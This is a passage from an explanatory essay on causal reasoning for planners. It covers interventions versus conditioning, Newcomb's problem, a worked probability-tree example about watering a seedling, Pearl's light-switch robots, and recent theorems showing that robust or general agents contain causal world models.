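On the intervention reading, a planner needs a causal graph and a mechanism for each variable. It doesn't have to anticipate each action, since doing two things at once means replacing two mechanisms. Pearl gives the example of diagnosing a faulty circuit, where the circuit diagram is enough to work out what replacing any component would do.

The planner also has to decide which variable is the act. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a computer would contain transistors but no basic item called "the action". The planner can treat part of the machine as a single variable, but this may discard information that matters. For example, if some choices take more computation than others and the machine might overheat, the result depends on how the machine reaches its choice as well as on what it chooses.

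The forum post *Decision theory* shows that a planner's choice can depend on where in the causal graph it intervenes. In Newcomb's problem, a planner that intervenes on its final action does not change the prediction, so it takes both boxes. If it intervenes on its own circuitry, which the predictor has examined, the prediction changes too, and it takes one box. With a 99% accurate predictor, this second intervention gives the million a probability of 0.99 for one-boxing circuitry and 0.01 for two-boxing circuitry, the same figures that conditioning gave.

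One can also intervene on the output of the algorithm that the circuitry runs. This matters when two machines run the same algorithm but can't examine each other. Suppose each can cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the other machine cooperates with probability p, intervening on one's own action gives an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so defecting looks better. Intervening on the shared output gives 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

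A commenter on the post objects to using a variable for an abstract computation to link events in two machines. We may be unable to determine whether two programs always give the same output, and then we can't tell which machines the variable influences. The do-operator doesn't determine which variable to intervene on, since it can be applied to whichever one we choose.

### Similarity: an ordering of worlds, or equations with noise

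On the similarity reading, a planner needs to know which A-worlds are closest to each world it considers possible. Pearl complained in 1994 that imaging leaves this choice almost unconstrained. He later added that there are far too many possible worlds for a human brain to hold, so it is a puzzle how people find the closest one so easily. Twenty yes-or-no variables allow more than a million worlds. If each variable has at most three direct causes, a causal graph can describe the same variables with at most 160 probabilities.

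Those probabilities are enough for interventions but not for every counterfactual. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, we need structural equations, or some knowledge of their properties, to calculate what would have happened in a case whose outcome we already know. The noise terms in these equations correspond to the exogenous variables in Huber's models.

### One small tree

*Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Genewein, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) shows how to condition, intervene and calculate counterfactuals on the same probability tree. A probability tree represents a process as a series of branching steps, with a probability on each branch. Earlier steps can influence later ones, but not the reverse.

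In this invented example, half of all days are hot and half are mild. A gardener waters a seedling on 80% of hot days and 20% of mild ones, and the seedling then lives or dies.

| Day | Watered | Probability of reaching this point | Probability that the seedling then lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Yes | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Hot | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mild | Yes | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mild | No | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Let E be that the seedling lives and A that the gardener waters it. To condition on A, we remove every path without watering and rescale the whole tree. This makes a hot day more likely, because most watering happens on hot days:

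P(E|A) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74

P(E|not-A) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74

Watering seems to do nothing, because its benefit and the harm done by the heat cancel exactly. To intervene, we go to the branching point just before the watering, remove the unwanted branch and rescale only there. The weather keeps its old probabilities:

P(E|do(A)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.80

P(E|do(not-A)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50

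Now suppose the gardener didn't water the seedling and it died. To ask whether water would have saved it, we first condition on what happened, which raises the probability of a hot day to 0.09/0.13, or 0.69. We then intervene to add the water, and return everything after that point to its original uncertainty:

P(it would have lived) = 0.69 × 0.7 + 0.31 × 0.9 = 0.76

Genewein and colleagues' method carries over to the supposed world only what we learn about steps before the supposed action. The last step therefore gives a seedling that died on a mild day a 0.9 chance of living in the supposed world. This may seem wrong, because water makes no difference on mild days and the seedling would presumably have died anyway, perhaps because of slugs. If the slugs were already there, they belong before the watering in the tree.

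Suppose, then, that hidden facts settle in advance how each seedling would do with and without water, and that water never kills one. None of the seedlings that died on mild days would have lived, but two-thirds of those that died unwatered on hot days would have:

P(it would have lived) = 0.69 × 0.67 = 0.46

Both trees give the same probabilities for every observation and intervention involving the weather, the watering and the seedling. They differ only in where the uncertainty enters, which the noise terms in structural equations specify. Imaging at the start of the day gives 0.80 and 0.50 on either tree, so a planner that only has to choose an action doesn't need this information.

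The order of learning and supposing also matters. If we learn that the seedling lived and then suppose that someone watered it, the probability of a hot day is 0.39. If we suppose the watering first and then learn that the seedling lived, the probability is 0.44, because a watered seedling often survives the heat.

Acts with probability zero are still a problem for the trees. If the gardener never waters, Genewein and colleagues' algorithm for conditioning treats the remaining branches as equally likely, a choice they call arbitrary. If only one day in ten were hot, conditioning on watering would give hot and mild days equal weight and put the seedling's chance at 0.80. An intervention would keep the probability of a hot day at one in ten and give 0.88.

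A tree does allow an intervention that makes "not A" true, by removing A at each branching point and keeping the other options in their old proportions. For the group facing three buttons this gives 0.9, the same as Pearl's formula for imaging, and it relies on the same assumption about how people would choose if they couldn't press A. The drawback is size, since a tree for twenty yes-or-no variables has as many paths as there are worlds.

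### Two robots and a light switch

Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, uses causal graphs to explain sentences of the form "you ought to do A if C". He takes such a sentence to mean that if you observe, believe or know C, the expected utility of doing A is much higher than that of not doing it. Unlike Finlay, he reasons from the means to the end. He also replaces exact probabilities with ranks of surprise. Possibilities with rank 0 are serious ones, and those at each higher rank are far less likely than those at the rank below.

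In his example, one robot complains that it is too dark, and another tells it that it ought to push the light switch up. The first robot answers that the switch is already up. The second then tells the first that it ought to push the switch down.

A normal switch turns the light on when it is up, and an abnormal switch, which has rank 1, turns it on when it is down. When the second robot hears that it is dark, the switch could be normal and down, which has rank 0, or abnormal and up, which has rank 1. Pushing the switch up doesn't change its type, so the light should come on. Once the robot learns that the switch is already up, only an abnormal switch can explain the darkness, so pushing it down should turn the light on.

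Conditioning would treat pushing the switch up the same as finding it up. If it is dark and the switch is up, the switch must be abnormal, so conditioning on both "up" and "dark" would count against pushing it up. Pearl's calculation instead restores a possibility that observing "dark" had ruled out, in which a normal switch is up and the light is on.

To do this, the planner must know which observed facts will still hold after the action. The darkness may not last, because the switch affects it, but the type of switch should stay the same. Pearl assumes that things stay as they are unless something causes them to change, and he adds at least one unit of surprise for an uncaused change.

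Pearl claims that to pick out the closest worlds causally, one only has to add to an agent's beliefs a graph whose arrows never form a loop. If the agent also has values, it can then work out what it ought to do. Taken literally, the claim is a little too strong, because the light-switch calculation also assumes that things persist, with a number for each variable that measures how surprising an uncaused change would be. Pearl's conclusion accordingly mentions both the graph and persistence.

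The planner also needs to represent what it can control. Pearl's criterion supports "if it is cloudy, you ought to take an umbrella", but without this information it also supports "if it is cloudy and you have no umbrella, you ought to stop the rain". He would block the second by adding preconditions to the graph, so that an attempt to stop the rain has no effect unless they hold.

Pearl distinguishes *not doing A* from *doing not-A*. If the agent doesn't do A, things take their usual course, while doing not-A is an intervention that makes A false. Suppose a neighbour could water the seedling every day, giving it a 0.80 chance of living. If she leaves it to the gardener's usual habits, its chance is 0.74. If she stops the gardener from watering it, its chance is 0.50. So her watering adds 0.06 compared with leaving things alone, and 0.30 compared with preventing any watering. Pearl's definition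 compares doing A with not doing it, though he says one could also require A to be much better than doing not-A.

### What data can't settle

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that a planner can almost never avoid causal assumptions just by collecting enough data. The paper sorts questions into three layers. Observational questions are about probabilities such as P(E|A), interventional questions are about probabilities such as P(E|do(A)), and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened to people had they acted differently.

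One of their models, with invented patients, gives different answers at each layer. The survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a drug than among those who don't. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Among patients who went without the drug and died, only about 2% would have lived with it. Among those who went without it and lived, about 90% would have died with it, so the physicians had chosen well which patients to treat.

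A complete set of structural equations determines the answers at every layer. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that the answers at a higher layer also determine those below. According to Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every set of structural equations, in a precise mathematical sense, some other set gives the same answers at one layer but different answers at the layer above. More data of the same kind or more computing power therefore wouldn't determine the answers at the higher layer.

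Experiments can likewise leave a counterfactual undetermined, as with the kidney patient whose keyhole operation failed. The two seedling trees give the same probabilities for the results of every intervention, but different probabilities that water would have saved the dead seedling.

The theorem doesn't rule out learning about causes by combining observations with assumptions. In the kidney stone example, the adjustment formula answered a question about interventions from observational data, given a graph in which stone size was the only confounder. Ibeling and Icard prove that without such assumptions, substantive causal inference is possible only for a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is small in a topological sense. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies finite, deterministic models that produce the same observed history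 but different results under intervention, and measures how far beyond the observations one must go to decide between them.

### Recovering a model from choices

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) shows how to derive a person's causal model from her preferences over interventions, rather than from data. These interventions include setting variables and following conditional plans such as "if the soil is dry, turn on the sprinkler". If she is indifferent between turning on the sprinkler and turning it on while also making the soil wet, this suggests that she expects the sprinkler to wet the soil anyway.

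Halpern and Piermont prove that her preferences fit some causal model, with probabilities for the outside factors and utilities for the outcomes, if and only if they satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires consistency between plans that lead to the same basic acts. The others require that:

- she has no doubts about the equations;
- each intervention has a definite result for every other variable;
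- setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing;
- influence never runs in a circle.

Her preferences may still fit several models. If she doesn't care whether the soil is wet, she will be indifferent to wetting it whatever she believes about the sprinkler. Her preferences determine a unique model, at least for the circumstances she takes seriously, only if they always single out one result.

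The proof also derives an ordering of worlds from her preferences. A world counts as closer the later in the causal order it first differs from the actual world. If two worlds first differ from it at the same variable, the closer is whichever better follows the equations from there on. This makes precise the idea that causation explains closeness. The result assumes that the options are interventions, so it doesn't help with Newcomb's problem.

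Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a similar result about agents that perform well after interventions on the process that generates their data. They measure an agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible performance. If its regret stays within a bound across a large enough set of interventions, one can derive an approximate causal model from its policies, or an exact one if the policies are optimal. Researchers already knew that a causal model is sufficient for finding good policies after an intervention. This result shows that an agent that does well across so many interventions must have learned one.

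An agent that never faces such changes may manage with correlations, like someone who only ever reads a barometer.

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, concerns agents that pursue many different goals. In the paper, a world model gives the probability of each next state after each action. The paper's theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other, and that it always responds to the same situation and goal in the same way.

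An agent's choices can reveal such probabilities. Suppose an agent can aim for a lever to pay out either at most k times in 100 pulls or more than k times. If it switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 30, the lever probably pays about 30% of the time. Longer sequences of pulls give more accurate estimates. In the theorem, for an agent that can achieve every goal up to a given depth, the error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of that depth, so halving the error takes goals about four times as deep. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals. For goals of depth one, however, the theorem gives only a trivial bound. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments, to randomness in the agent's choices, and to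 less general agents.

The 2025 theorem doesn't show whether an agent plans by conditioning or by intervening. If the agent sees the whole state, no hidden common cause can link its action to what happens next, so both readings give the same probabilities.

Containing a model may not mean using it. Richens and colleagues call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning an accurate world model, because one can calculate the model from the policy. But the theorem would also apply to a lookup table that listed a good action for every situation and goal. An engineer could recover the transition probabilities from the table, although looking up an action doesn't involve them.
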